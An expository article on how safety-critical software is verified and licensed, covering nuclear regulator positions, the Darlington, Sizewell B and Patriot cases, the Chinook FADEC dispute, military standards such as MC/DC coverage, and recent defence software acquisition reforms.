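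The results still show a benefit from diversity. In the figures from Knight and Leveson's reply, a single program failed on 0.0007 of inputs, and three programs with a majority vote failed on 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If failures had been independent at the same average rate, the improvement would have been more than 400-fold. In the NASA experiment, voting reduced failures from 0.006 to 0.0002, a factor of 30. According to Daniels and Tudor, the software researcher Les Hatton later used Knight and Leveson's data to estimate the gain from three versions at five to nine times. They add that other researchers doubted whether several versions are always a better use of money than one good program, because the answer depends on how strongly the versions' failures are correlated, which nobody knows how to measure in advance.

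Cost used to discourage people from writing several versions of a program, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun experimenting again with many versions written to the same specification, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The lower cost doesn't settle whether the versions fail independently.

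### What nuclear regulators accept

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software has built these results into its common positions. It treats any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands with "extreme caution". If an operator has set a reliability target, the task force recommends statistical testing where practicable. It also wants the project to start with a settled plan for showing that the system meets the target.

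The regulators don't accept simply multiplying the failure probabilities of two diverse systems to get the probability that both fail. If either system alone can shut down the reactor, that probability lies between zero and the failure probability of the more reliable system, and the operator has to argue for a conservative figure within that range. The task force regards complete independence as "extremely hard (usually impossible)" to demonstrate. It accepts some unknown dependence, as long as the operator has removed the shared causes of failure that the operator can find and the reactor still shuts down safely. It admits that engineers choose methods for making programs differ mainly by judgement.

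The operator also can't make up for poor software by adding more of it. The common position does not let an operator replace one system that fails once in 10,000 demands with four that each fail once in ten, although multiplying the four failure probabilities gives the same figure. Each diverse program must satisfy the normal requirements for safety software. Early supporters of N-version programming had hoped that voting would allow less testing of each version, and some had suggested buying programs by mail from hobbyists.

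The task force requires functional diversity wherever possible, such as one trip that responds to pressure and another that responds to temperature. The programs solve different problems, so their programmers are less likely to make the same mistake. Functional diversity also gives some protection against errors in the requirements, which three programs written from one specification would all share. But two such systems may run on the same operating system, or use the same model of "smart" sensor with its own built-in software. The operator must find these shared elements and justify each one, including any shared compilers and test methods.

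The task force recommends considering a simple second safety system without a computer when the first one uses a computer. The second system shares no code with the first, and it may be simple enough to have no design faults at all, an idea Littlewood introduced in 1998. If the computer fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the simple system contains any design fault, the chance that design faults make both fail on a given demand is at most about one in a million. The calculation doesn't require the two systems to fail independently, because a system without design faults can't share one with the computer. Engineers still have to justify the one-in-a-hundred figure and allow separately for worn-out parts and for requirements that are wrong in both systems.

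## How reactor protection software is verified and licensed

An operator who wants to run a reactor with a computerised shutdown system has to convince a regulator that the software is safe. Even without finding a fault, the regulator can refuse a licence if the evidence is missing or nobody can follow it, and a finished power station then earns nothing. This nearly happened at Darlington in Canada in 1989, and regulators now try to settle what evidence they expect long before a plant is ready to start.

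The eleven members of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software are regulators and technical advisers to regulators. In the task force's 2026 common position, "shall" marks a practice that every member considers necessary, and "should" marks one that most members support. Some "should" practices were first proposed as "shall" but did not get unanimous agreement. Neither word has legal force by itself, because national rules determine what is compulsory. An operator may propose a different practice, though the task force warns that this could be hard to justify. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attends the meetings and publishes the document as a technical reference, but does not endorse it for its own regulatory use.

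### Agreeing on the evidence first

The operator and the regulator must agree on a safety demonstration plan at the start of the project. The plan sets out what work will show that the system is safe, who will do it and how independent they will be. It also states when each piece of evidence will be delivered and what it is meant to support.

This saves money and reduces disputes. The task force reports that deficiencies have caused costly delays in several nuclear software projects, and that compliance with a standard is often not convincing evidence that a system is safe enough. If the regulator sees the plan early, it can point out gaps while the operator can still change the design. The operator can also drop evidence that doesn't support any claim.

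A safety case for the high-pressure trip might start from the claim that the reactor shuts down in time whenever the pressure passes the limit. The task force recommends dividing such a claim into three parts. The first is that the requirement is right, which the operator might support with calculations of how fast pressure rises in an accident. The second is that the system meets the requirement, and the evidence for this includes design reviews, code analysis and tests. The third is that both stay true for as long as the plant runs, which depends on maintenance procedures and periodic tests.

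An argument must connect each piece of evidence to its claim. Statistical test results, for example, must be backed by evidence that the plant simulator is realistic. The operator must also include results that count against a claim, such as failed tests. The task force warns regulators about operators who "juggle with assumptions" during negotiations to make a system look safer than the evidence supports.

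A formal layout of claims, arguments and evidence is optional. The task force admits that many member countries have no systematic way to demonstrate that software is safe, apart from procedures for negotiation between operator and regulator. The decision therefore still depends on judgement, though a safety case lets an assessor see which step to dispute.

### From plant analysis to code

The requirements for the trip computer come from an analysis of the whole plant, and the operator must check them against that analysis for mistakes, gaps and contradictions. The requirements must give the valid range of every input and state what the computer does when a sensor fails. A document that met this rule would have had to cover the failed pressure sensor described earlier.

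Programmers, process engineers and regulators all have to understand the same document. The task force notes that greater mathematical precision can make the document harder for some of them to read, and asks for a compromise that preserves safety.

A failure in one part of a redundant safety system must not disable the other parts. The program must also check for impossible conditions. For instance, after sending a command to open a valve, it waits a fixed time and then confirms that the valve's status signals indicate "open" and do not also indicate "closed". A separate hardware timer, called a watchdog, detects a program stuck in a loop. Designers must also minimize the data stored from one cycle to the next, because this makes the program easier to verify and its statistical test results more convincing.

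The coding rules ban many common commercial programming techniques. A phone app requests more memory from the operating system whenever it needs some. A program that does this might run out of memory after months of operation, so the task force prohibits the practice in protection software. Programmers write in a restricted, safe part of the programming language, use arrays of fixed length, and avoid interrupts and routines that call themselves unless these make the program simpler. If they switch to a new version of the compiler, which translates their code into machine instructions, they must retest the affected software unless they can show that the instructions are identical.

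### Checking each step

At the end of each phase, the output must be verified against the specification that phase started from. For safety systems, the verifiers are independent of the team that designed and wrote the software, and both teams keep written records of any communication that could affect the results. The tests must run every line of code and try the values on either side of every limit.

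Testing software around limits matters because a program may take a different path at one particular value and fail only there. By contrast, an engineer who knows that a pump works at two pressures can usually assume that it works at the pressures in between.

An independent assessment follows verification. The assessors must come from outside the supplier's organisation and must not have taken part in developing or buying the system. They examine the final version and, where practical, use different tools from the developers, so that a defect in one tool doesn't mislead both groups. The developers must answer the assessors' questions, and the assessors record their judgment of the answers. The task force also warns that assessors who are too distant from the system may lack the information and familiarity they need to find its faults.

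Testers validate the software on the same kind of hardware that the plant will use. They write down the expected outputs before each test, then feed the system simulated accidents. They are independent of the people who wrote the requirements and the software, and they report anomalies without suggesting how to fix them. After installation, the system goes through a long trial on site.

Every later change goes through much of this again. The rules for safety systems do not distinguish between major and minor changes, because a small mistake can disable a trip. The person making the change lists every affected part of the program, independent staff review the effect on safety, and the plant tests the new version on the installed computer.

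| Stage | Every member requires ("shall") | Most members recommend ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Safety demonstration | A plan agreed with the regulator at the start | Claims divided into requirements, implementation and operation |
| Requirements | Validation against the plant's safety analysis | Simulation of the requirements, when practical |
| Code | A safe subset of the language, with no dynamic memory | Automatic code generation by validated tools |
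| Verification | A check after every phase, and tests that run every line | Formal verification, and translation of the machine code back for comparison with the specification |
| Validation | Tests on the target hardware with simulated accidents | Statistical testing to estimate reliability |
| Changes | Impact analysis and independent review of each change | One change at a time |

The right-hand column includes both formal verification and statistical testing, the two methods with the firmest mathematical basis. Careful people can do everything the members unanimously require by reading, comparing and testing. Experts in formal methods are scarce, and a proof shows only that the software meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. An operator who wants credit for a formal method must document its limits and show that it has worked on a comparable project. All technical staff involved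 must be able to understand the notation used for the requirements.

### Darlington: finished software that nobody could judge

Darlington is a four-reactor station east of Toronto. Each reactor has two shutdown systems, one that drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid, called a poison. These were the first shutdown systems in Canada whose trip logic, which determines when to shut down the reactor, was implemented entirely in software. The main account of their licensing is in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993), which draws on interviews with the operator, the developer, the regulator's reviewer and both outside consultants.

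In 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, told the operator, Ontario Hydro, that it did not object in principle to computers but wanted the systems kept as simple as earlier ones. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) developed the systems. In 1985 the regulator's auditors found that the developers had sometimes ignored their own development plan and had started coding before the specification was issued. By 1987 the regulator doubted that the software did what the documents required, and it hired David Parnas, a software researcher then at Queen's University in Ontario.

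Parnas concluded that the documents were too vague for anyone to review the code against them. He recommended restructuring the software, documenting it again and running random tests. Ontario Hydro agreed to the documentation and the tests but refused to restructure. It argued, reasonably, that the code had a good record, that nobody had found a safety problem in it, and that rewriting it would lose the assurance already gained. An internal review in November 1988 found that the software did not meet its original design standards. The regulator still could not tell whether the record was good because the software was good or because nobody had thought of the tests that would expose its faults.

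In January 1989 Parnas proposed a solution. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes how it worked.

1. Engineers at AECL and Ontario Hydro wrote out the required behaviour of each shutdown system as mathematical tables.
2. A team of analysts went through the code and made a table for each subprogram, showing how its outputs depended on its inputs. These tables left out all the intermediate steps in the calculation.
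3. Another team, completely independent of the second, compared the two sets of tables. Where they differed mathematically, analysts worked out whether the difference would change what the program did.
4. The operator and developer presented the results to the regulator in a walkthrough, with an independent consultant as moderator.

The regulator's reviewer, Richard Taylor, wrote many of the proofs himself and questioned Ontario Hydro whenever his results differed from theirs.

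### One table, checked by hand

A table from the later redesign of the software shows why this notation helps. Operators can press an ON button to select a special limit on neutron power, above which the reactor trips, and an OFF button to cancel it. Wassyng and Lawford (2003), in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, give the rule for these buttons in four rows.

| ON button | OFF button | Special limit |
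|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Not pressed | No change |
| Not pressed | Pressed | Cancelled |
| Pressed | Not pressed | Requested |
| Pressed | Pressed | Requested |

A sound table has no overlaps (two rows never apply at once) and no gaps (some row always applies). Two buttons with two positions each give four combinations, and this table is sound because each combination appears in exactly one row.

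The next design document adds some physical detail. The computer accepts a press only after the button has been down for a set time, and treats a button that stays down much too long as stuck. Each button can now be not accepted, accepted, or stuck, which gives nine combinations for the two buttons. The new table covers each combination exactly once in five rows. One row gives the result "requested" whenever one or both buttons are stuck, which covers five combinations, and the other four rows cover one each.

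Suppose a programmer writes an instruction that requests the special limit if ON is pressed, followed by one that cancels it if OFF is pressed. When both buttons are down, the second instruction undoes the first. A four-row table derived from this code would have "Cancelled" in its last row. Anyone comparing the table with the requirement would see the mismatch at once, but a tester who pressed one button at a time would not find it.

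Tables help less with timing. Wassyng and Lawford describe how the developers and verifiers of the redesign read different timing tolerances into the same mathematical requirements, and each group thought the precise notation supported its reading.

### What the comparison found, and what it cost

The programs were small. Craigen and colleagues report 7,000 lines of FORTRAN for the rod system, 13,000 lines of Pascal for the poison system, and 6,000 lines of assembler, a low-level language, across both. When they asked for a more careful count, they learned that most of the rod system's lines were comments, and that only 1,362 lines of FORTRAN and 1,185 of assembler were executable. The specifications, code and proofs for each system still filled 25 three-inch binders.

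The work took about 35 person-years. At one point 25 to 30 people were doing it, mostly by hand, using a spreadsheet program to lay out the tables. Alan Wassyng joined as a contractor for a planned six weeks and stayed for nearly ten months.

Accounts of what the review found differ. Parnas said it exposed a major error, caused by ambiguous documentation, that all earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that no safety-related problem had turned up and that they had needed formal methods only to get the licence. The AECL engineer who led the requirements work saw no major discrepancies. The survey gives no total, but Craigen and colleagues concluded that there were some discrepancies and that the developers had changed the code in the few cases where safety was an issue. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher hired by Ontario Hydro, separately traced how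 the program could contribute to an accident. She found no error that would lead to a hazard, but her analysis led to 42 changes in the code.

The two shutdown computer systems cost about C$16 million, including hardware, and verification accounted for a quarter of that. The delay cost more, at C$20 million in interest for each month. According to the survey, it lasted at least two or three months and perhaps a year, which would have cost Ontario Hydro between C$40 million and C$240 million. The utility had expected computers to save it C$1 million. The higher figure may overstate the software's share, because vibration and faulty bearings were also holding up the station, as Parnas pointed out.

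The regulator allowed low-power operation in November 1989, after the inspection of the first system, and full power in February 1990. In its letter, the regulator called the software "acceptable for the present" but unsuitable in the longer term, and said it should be redesigned. According to Wassyng and colleagues, the licence allowed no changes to the software in the meantime, because the regulator could not judge even a small change without repeating the whole comparison.

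Ontario Hydro and AECL felt, with some justification, that the regulator had changed the rules during the project. The regulator identified a suitable international standard only in April 1988, after the code had been written. But the burden of proof was on the applicant, so the applicant bore the consequences of having no agreed method. Both sides therefore had good reason to agree on a plan before the next project began.

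### The redesign

Before rewriting anything, Ontario Hydro and AECL wrote a standard for safety-critical software and detailed procedures to support it, and kept the regulator informed. The new design followed information hiding, a principle that Parnas had recommended from the start. The engineers listed the changes they thought likely and confined each to a single part of the program, so that a later change would need only limited rechecking.

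They also made the tables easier to read. Plant engineers had found the 1989 versions almost unreadable. Wassyng and Lawford report that removing the special symbols and turning the tables sideways, to be read from left to right, made a large difference.

This time, verification went on alongside development. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, report that an automated theorem prover checked about 70% of the more than 200 blocks in the design. Engineers used manual arguments for the rest, which involved timing and the order in which parts of the program ran. They also repeated all of the prover's work by hand, since nobody had shown that the tool itself was free of faults. The prover's main practical benefit was speed, because after any change to the documents, the engineers could rerun all the automated proofs overnight and see which had failed.

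The regulator chose a slice of the finished software that the developers could not predict and went through it with them in detail, instead of following every step as it had before. Wassyng and colleagues think this is enough if the regulator already trusts the people and the process. It takes much less work than the original walkthrough, but it could miss a fault confined to another slice.

Lawford and Wassyng object to citing the original cost at Darlington as an argument against tables, because any formal method would have been hard to apply to software that was not written to be verified. They also warn against presenting proof as a way to reduce testing, since proofs apply to a model of the system and only tests run the system itself.

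### Sizewell B and the two British demands

Britain faced the same problem with a much larger program. Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor, began producing electricity in 1995. The software in its primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and critics doubted that anyone could assess that much code well enough.

As at Darlington, much of the analysis took place after the code was written. The owner, Nuclear Electric, brought in outside analysts who used a static analysis tool called MALPAS to compare the finished program with its specification. Other engineers compared the source code with the machine code stored in the computer's memory chips to find any faults the compiler had introduced. Separate tests put the equipment through thousands of simulated emergencies.

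Nuclear Electric originally wanted to claim that the primary system would fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but the safety case eventually relied on a figure of one in 1,000. At that rate, an emergency expected once in 1,000 years would go unprotected only once in a million years, but one expected every year would go unprotected once every 1,000 years, which is far too often. Sizewell B therefore has a simpler secondary system for the more frequent kinds of emergency, which uses magnetic components instead of software. This made safety less dependent on the retrospective analysis of 100,000 lines of code, although it did not settle whether such analysis can be thorough enough.

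Sizewell B also shaped the two demands that the British regulator now makes of important safety software. The first, "production excellence", requires the operator to show that the supplier followed modern standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. The second, "independent confidence-building", requires people independent of the supplier to examine the finished product, for example with static analysis and statistical tests. If the supplier's process had a weakness, the operator must do extra work to address it. The independent checks are required in any case, and they don't make up for poor production.

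Each of the two demands compensates for a limitation of the other. A well-run process can still produce a fault, which the independent analysts may catch. The analysts can't examine everything, so it matters that the product was probably good before they started.

### Newer plants and replacements

Hinkley Point C also has computerised protection. In 2009, when the plant was still a design on paper, the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected that the safety and control systems in this type of reactor were not independent enough of each other. The designers then added a back-up safety system without software to the British version, which was far cheaper at that stage than it would have been in a finished plant. EDF plans statistical tests of the main protection software for the independent part of the British safety case.

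American operators have mostly kept their old analogue protection equipment, but some are now replacing it. In 2022 Constellation applied to install a digital protection system at its two Limerick reactors in Pennsylvania, using Westinghouse's Common Q platform, a set of standard hardware and software that the NRC had already reviewed. Under the procedure Constellation used, the NRC can decide on an application from the design and development plans, before the supplier has finished the software and tested it at the factory. NRC inspectors can examine the later work.

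This procedure greatly reduces the risk of another Darlington, because the operator learns whether the regulator accepts its approach before paying for the whole system. But the regulator commits itself before seeing the finished program, so more depends on later inspections and on the operator's supervision of its supplier. The task force accepts prior approval of a platform as evidence only within the stated conditions of use, and the software written for the particular plant still needs its own assessment.

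### Devices bought off the shelf

Operators can't always dictate how their software is written. Manufacturers are replacing plain pressure sensors with "smart" ones that contain a small processor and a program. Suppliers sell most of these to other industries, so they have little reason to accommodate a nuclear customer, and they may regard the code as a trade secret. A supplier may also replace an ordinary sensor with a smart one without telling the buyer, so the task force requires purchasing procedures that would detect the substitution.

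The hidden program can be large. One sensor that nuclear engineers analysed had 16,000 lines of code for measuring and another 100,000 for communicating with other equipment.

The common position on these devices is close to the two British demands. The operator must compare the supplier's production process with a suitable safety standard and compensate for any gaps. It must also do confidence-building work independent of the supplier, such as static analysis, statistical testing or a study of the device's service record. The approval applies to one model, version, configuration and use.

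Whether the operator needs the device's source code depends on how much reliability it wants to claim. If the device may fail more often than once in 100 demands, the operator may not need the code. For a claim of one failure in 100, the task force expects the operator to obtain and analyse it, but recognises that some suppliers will refuse. In that case, the operator has to show that it tried to get the code and that no suitable device without software was available, and run statistical tests instead. A less favoured alternative is to combine different devices, each assessed for a weaker claim, and argue that they are unlikely to fail together. For a claim of one failure in 1,000, the task force expects the full set of rules to be applied, including analysis of the source code and the circuits. A supplier that keeps its code secret can therefore still sell to a nuclear plant, but only for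 jobs where the plant can tolerate a fairly unreliable device.

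## How military software is verified and accepted

A military buyer usually decides for itself whether the software it ordered and paid for is good enough, whereas a nuclear regulator judges software that someone else bought. The military buyer can therefore send in its own checkers while the developer is still writing the requirements, but it can also overrule them if it wants the weapon badly enough.

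### Who pays the checkers

Hecht and colleagues compared military and nuclear software verification for the US nuclear regulator and the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for power companies. An Air Force laboratory published the results. On major projects, the Department of Defense paid a separate organisation to verify the software, usually from the requirements stage onwards. In the American nuclear industry, developers paid for verification and used mostly their own staff. The regulator accepted or rejected the resulting system but left the design methods to the developer.

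In a 1991 survey, nuclear developers gave practical reasons for using their own people for verification. The work comes in bursts, so bringing in staff from other departments each time is inefficient. Outsiders also take a long time to learn the project's tools and vocabulary, and the developers had little money for verification.

The main advantage of the military arrangement is that checking starts before the programmers have finished. A team that arrives later may find just as many faults, but Hecht and colleagues expected developers to correct only the most serious ones at that stage. A buyer who relies entirely on late checks will probably accept software with known weaknesses.

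It is harder to establish whether independence makes software more reliable. Hecht's company had audited programs verified by the developers' own staff and found no gross deficiencies that it could attribute to the practice. Canadian regulators told Hecht and colleagues that the outside review at Darlington found nothing serious enough to stop the project, but found more than 60 places where the code departed from its requirements, good design practice or the rules of the language. The researchers took these seriously because several small flaws can combine to cause a serious failure. Even so, they found no real evidence that a high degree of organisational independence produces more reliable software.

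They also lacked general data linking verification methods or spending to reliability. That doesn't show verification is useless, because measuring its effect would require failure records from many similar programs that had received different amounts of checking, and critical programs are few and rarely alike. The researchers did credit verification with the more modest benefits of forcing developers to produce something outsiders can understand and removing the kinds of fault that reviewers have seen before.

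They also expected the two arrangements to become more alike. As the military bought more commercial software and reused more of its own, its checkers would more often review finished products that they could only accept, reject or restrict.

### What the top grade requires

MIL-STD-882E only outlines the work that each criticality index requires. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) lists the tasks in more detail. The selection below shows how the work increases with criticality.

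| Task | Index 4 | Index 3 | Index 2 | Index 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test each small unit of code separately | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run every statement at least once | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test invalid inputs and equipment failures | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspect the code in detail for faults | No | No | No | Yes |
| Show that each condition affects the outcome by itself | No | No | No | Yes |

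At index 1, engineers also trace each safety function through the program to confirm that every path leads where it should and that no unused code remains. They check that every variable and statement in a critical module has a defined purpose. When developers change a safety function at index 3 or above, they rerun all its tests. They do the same for ordinary software that isn't isolated from the safety software.

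The contractor must do this work only if the contract requires it. When a contract cites MIL-STD-882E without naming specific tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements apply. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities warn that a project whose contract leaves out the safety tasks will probably fall short of the services' requirements. They label many of the tasks "best practice", and the buyer and developer can agree to change the list. Independent reviews of the requirements, design and code take place only if the customer orders them. The nuclear regulators' task force, by contrast, requires independent verification for every safety system.

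A program manager can also leave the required work undone. The Department of Defense standard then requires engineers to record the software's contribution to the system's risk as "high" for software with index 1 or "serious" for software with index 2. The manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment for the official with the authority to accept the risk. A representative of the weapon's users must agree in writing before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

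A reactor operator cannot accept a risk on the regulator's behalf in this way. The military rule makes sense for an army at war, because soldiers may be safer with a doubtful weapon than with none. But the buyer, the users and the official who accepts the risk all belong to the same department, and all may be under pressure to get the weapon into service.

### Four tests instead of eight

The last task in the table, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), comes from civil aviation, where DO-178C requires it for Level A software. Coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests have exercised.

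Suppose an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help it slow down after landing, may open only if the pilot has selected reverse thrust (A) and there is weight on the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C). The program checks whether "A and (B or C)" is true. Each of the three conditions can be true or false, so there are eight combinations.

A tester could give every condition both values with only two tests, one with everything true and one with everything false. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or" between B and C, the program would pass both tests but keep the reversers shut whenever the aircraft had only one set of wheels on the runway.

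MC/DC requires a pair of tests for each condition. The two tests must differ only in that condition and give different outcomes. Four tests are enough to provide the pairs for all three conditions.

| Test | A: reverse selected | B: weight on left wheels | C: weight on right wheels | Reversers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
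| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The code with the programmer's mistaken "and" fails test 1. A decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

The four tests can still miss a fault. If the programmer wrote "B or C, but not both", the program would pass all four and the coverage tool would report 100%, but the reversers would stay shut on an ordinary landing with both sets of wheels down. Anyone working from the requirements would test that landing early. Developers following DO-178C therefore have to derive their tests from the requirements, and they use coverage to find code those tests have not exercised. Coverage also can't reveal a condition the programmer forgot, because there is no code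 for it to measure.

### Nuclear-weapon software

Most verification looks for honest mistakes, but the US Air Force also looks for sabotage in software that can affect the arming or release of a nuclear weapon. The public rules are in the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022). In the strictest check, the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, a team must establish that the software performs its authorised functions when it receives authorisation, and does nothing else.

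The team must be independent of the developer in its management, funding and technical work, and cannot belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, nobody below the commander of a major command or the director of an agency may be in charge of both. A member who leaves the team cannot work for the developer on the same project for three years or one full release cycle, whichever is longer.

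The checkers write their own requirements and tests, and they obtain their tools from the original suppliers, not from the developer. They don't tell the developer how they test, and their fault reports should not reveal which procedure exposed the fault. If a fault looks deliberate, they report it directly to the Air Force's nuclear safety office. At the end, they compile the source code themselves and compare the result, bit for bit, with the program the developer delivered, so nobody can substitute a different version after the analysis.

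The tests are secret because a dishonest programmer who knew them could write code that behaves well only during testing. The secrecy also prevents honest developers from using the same tests to find their mistakes earlier. For reactor software, by contrast, developers and verifiers only have to put important communications in writing.

Even here the buyer keeps some influence, because the program office chooses the checking organisation, although the nuclear safety office must approve the choice. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the analysis works, because the results concern nuclear weapons and are seldom public.

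### Trials by people who did not buy the weapon

Testers also have to find out whether ordinary troops can use the weapon in combat-like conditions. In 1983 Congress created an office to oversee this testing, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, because many members distrusted the trials that the services ran on weapons they wanted to buy. The services still run most of the trials, but the director approves the test plans for major projects, then reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works for its users.

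A major project cannot legally move beyond low-rate production until the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation has reported. But the director has no veto, and many weapons can be built during low-rate production. The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, after long delays to a simulator that the final trials required. By then Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 900 of the aircraft.

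Trials can also be badly designed. The GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, reported in the early 1990s that defence projects had tested software against inaccurate models or never tested the whole system together. It also found that requirements were often vague or kept changing. An upgrade to the warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado was expected to finish eight years late.

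### Patriot: a clock that drifted

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery was guarding the area but never fired at the missile. The fullest technical account is the General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer calculated a small region of sky, called the range gate, where the missile should appear next. If it appeared there, the computer kept tracking it. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time, which the system's clock counted in tenths of a second.

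The computer converted this count into seconds using 24-bit numbers. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer's value was slightly too small. The error was about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, it had grown to about a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
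|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The program subtracted one clock reading from another, so an equal error in both would have almost cancelled. Robert Skeel, a specialist in numerical computing, explained later in 1992 that the errors did not cancel because programmers had added a more accurate conversion to cope with fast missiles but had not used it everywhere in the program. One reading could therefore be accurate while the other was not.

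The Army had designed Patriot for use in Europe, where it would shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 and move every few hours. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in place for days and faced missiles flying at about Mach 5. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. An endurance test would have exposed the drift, but the Army ran one only after the attack.

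The Army had received a warning two weeks earlier, on 11 February, when the office in charge of Patriot got Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. After about 20 hours, the shift would reach 50% and the system could no longer track a Scud. Nobody at the office did this simple calculation, because officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for so long. American commanders could have collected similar data, but they chose not to use portable recorders for fear of shutting the system down.

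The office released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so a precise instruction to restart might have been enough. MIL-STD-882E, written two decades later, advises engineers not to rely on procedures and training alone against a catastrophic hazard, but a clear procedure was the only protection the crews could have had until the new software arrived.

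According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the tape with the correction reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. The General Accounting Office says it arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Both dates can be right, since the tape still had to travel across the country to Dhahran during the war. A working clock would not have guaranteed an interception, because investigators later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot's engagements during the war.

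Patriot had a validation problem as well as a coding fault. The software was adequate for the use its designers expected, but the Army changed how it used the system and didn't update the tests quickly enough to match. Slow delivery also did harm, because the corrected software existed nine days before the attack.

### Chinook: software the testers would not clear

In the early 1990s Boeing was upgrading the Royal Air Force's Chinook helicopters to the Mk 2 version, in which a computer called FADEC (full authority digital engine control) regulated the fuel supply to the engines. During a ground test in the United States in 1989, an engine with this system had run too fast and badly damaged a helicopter. The Ministry of Defence later recovered damages from the engine's manufacturer.

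The ministry's test establishment at Boscombe Down wanted proof that the software was sound. A contractor, EDS-Scicon, stopped its static analysis after covering 18% of the code, having listed 486 anomalies. Boscombe Down concluded that nobody could verify the software in that form. It wanted the code rewritten and did not recommend the aircraft for service. The RAF still began flying the Mk 2 in November 1993, with limits on its weight.

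On 1 June 1994, Boscombe Down suspended its own trial flights of the Chinook Mk 2. The next day, a Mk 2 flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland in poor visibility, and all 29 people on board died. Two senior RAF officers found the pilots grossly negligent. The government withdrew that finding in 2011, after a review led by the retired judge Lord Philip.

The ministry and the manufacturers argued that the 486 anomalies mostly concerned documentation and programming style, and that none had been shown to endanger the aircraft. They said static analysis suited code written with such analysis in mind, which this code was not, and they preferred to rely on other tests and flight experience. They also did not consider the software safety-critical, because a Chinook can fly on one engine.

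Boscombe Down objected because its engineers could not trace the code back to clear requirements, so they had no sound way to tell harmless anomalies from dangerous ones. Critics of the ministry added that a second engine is little protection if the first runs fast enough to wreck the helicopter, which had nearly happened in 1989.

The crash does not settle whether the software was safe. Accident investigators found no sign of engine failure and concluded that both engines were delivering similar power at impact. But the helicopter carried no flight recorder, so nobody could rule out a brief malfunction earlier. The Mk 2's later years of service are better evidence that the software was safe, though they don't show what the RAF could reasonably have known in 1993. The number 486 also can't be converted into a failure rate. Boscombe Down seems to have been right that the evidence was inadequate,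 even if the software was safe.

Boscombe Down could only give advice, but the Canadian regulator, which faced the same difficulty at Darlington, kept a finished power station shut until it had an answer. In both cases, outsiders had to reconstruct an argument for finished code that its developers had not written to be analysed. Static analysis and proof did find real faults in two other military programs of the period, the British naval system SHOLIS and the software of the C-130J transport aircraft (both covered in a later section).

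The ministry paid about £259 million for its next Chinooks, eight Mk 3 helicopters delivered from 2001, but the contract did not secure the evidence needed to show that the cockpit software met British standards. This time the safety authorities' judgement was binding. They would let the helicopters fly only in clear weather and above 500 feet, so the aircraft sat in storage for years.

### The push for speed

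American defence officials now mostly complain that software arrives too late. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls for software that developers can change quickly and users can still trust. It proposes replacing documents that people check by hand with evidence that a machine can check, where possible. An assessor may need weeks to reread a design document after a change, while a computer can rerun tests or a proof overnight, as at Darlington after the redesign.

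They also recommended programming languages that prevent common memory errors. They made no recommendation about how to use AI, because it was changing too fast, but they expected that AI tools would do much of the coding and that people would still need to review it. One study they cited found security weaknesses in 24% to 29% of AI-generated code in a sample of open-source projects. Newer models may do better, but writing code much faster also produces much more code to review.

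In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Software Acquisition Pathway the Pentagon's preferred route for developing software, including weapons software. Congress and the Pentagon had created this route around 2020 so that projects could deliver usable software within a year and update it at least annually. In spring 2025 the Pentagon also launched the Software Fast Track, or SWFT, to shorten the security approval that software needs before it can run on military networks. Under this plan, suppliers provide a list of their software's components and an outside firm's assessment, and automated tools do some of the human reviewers' work.

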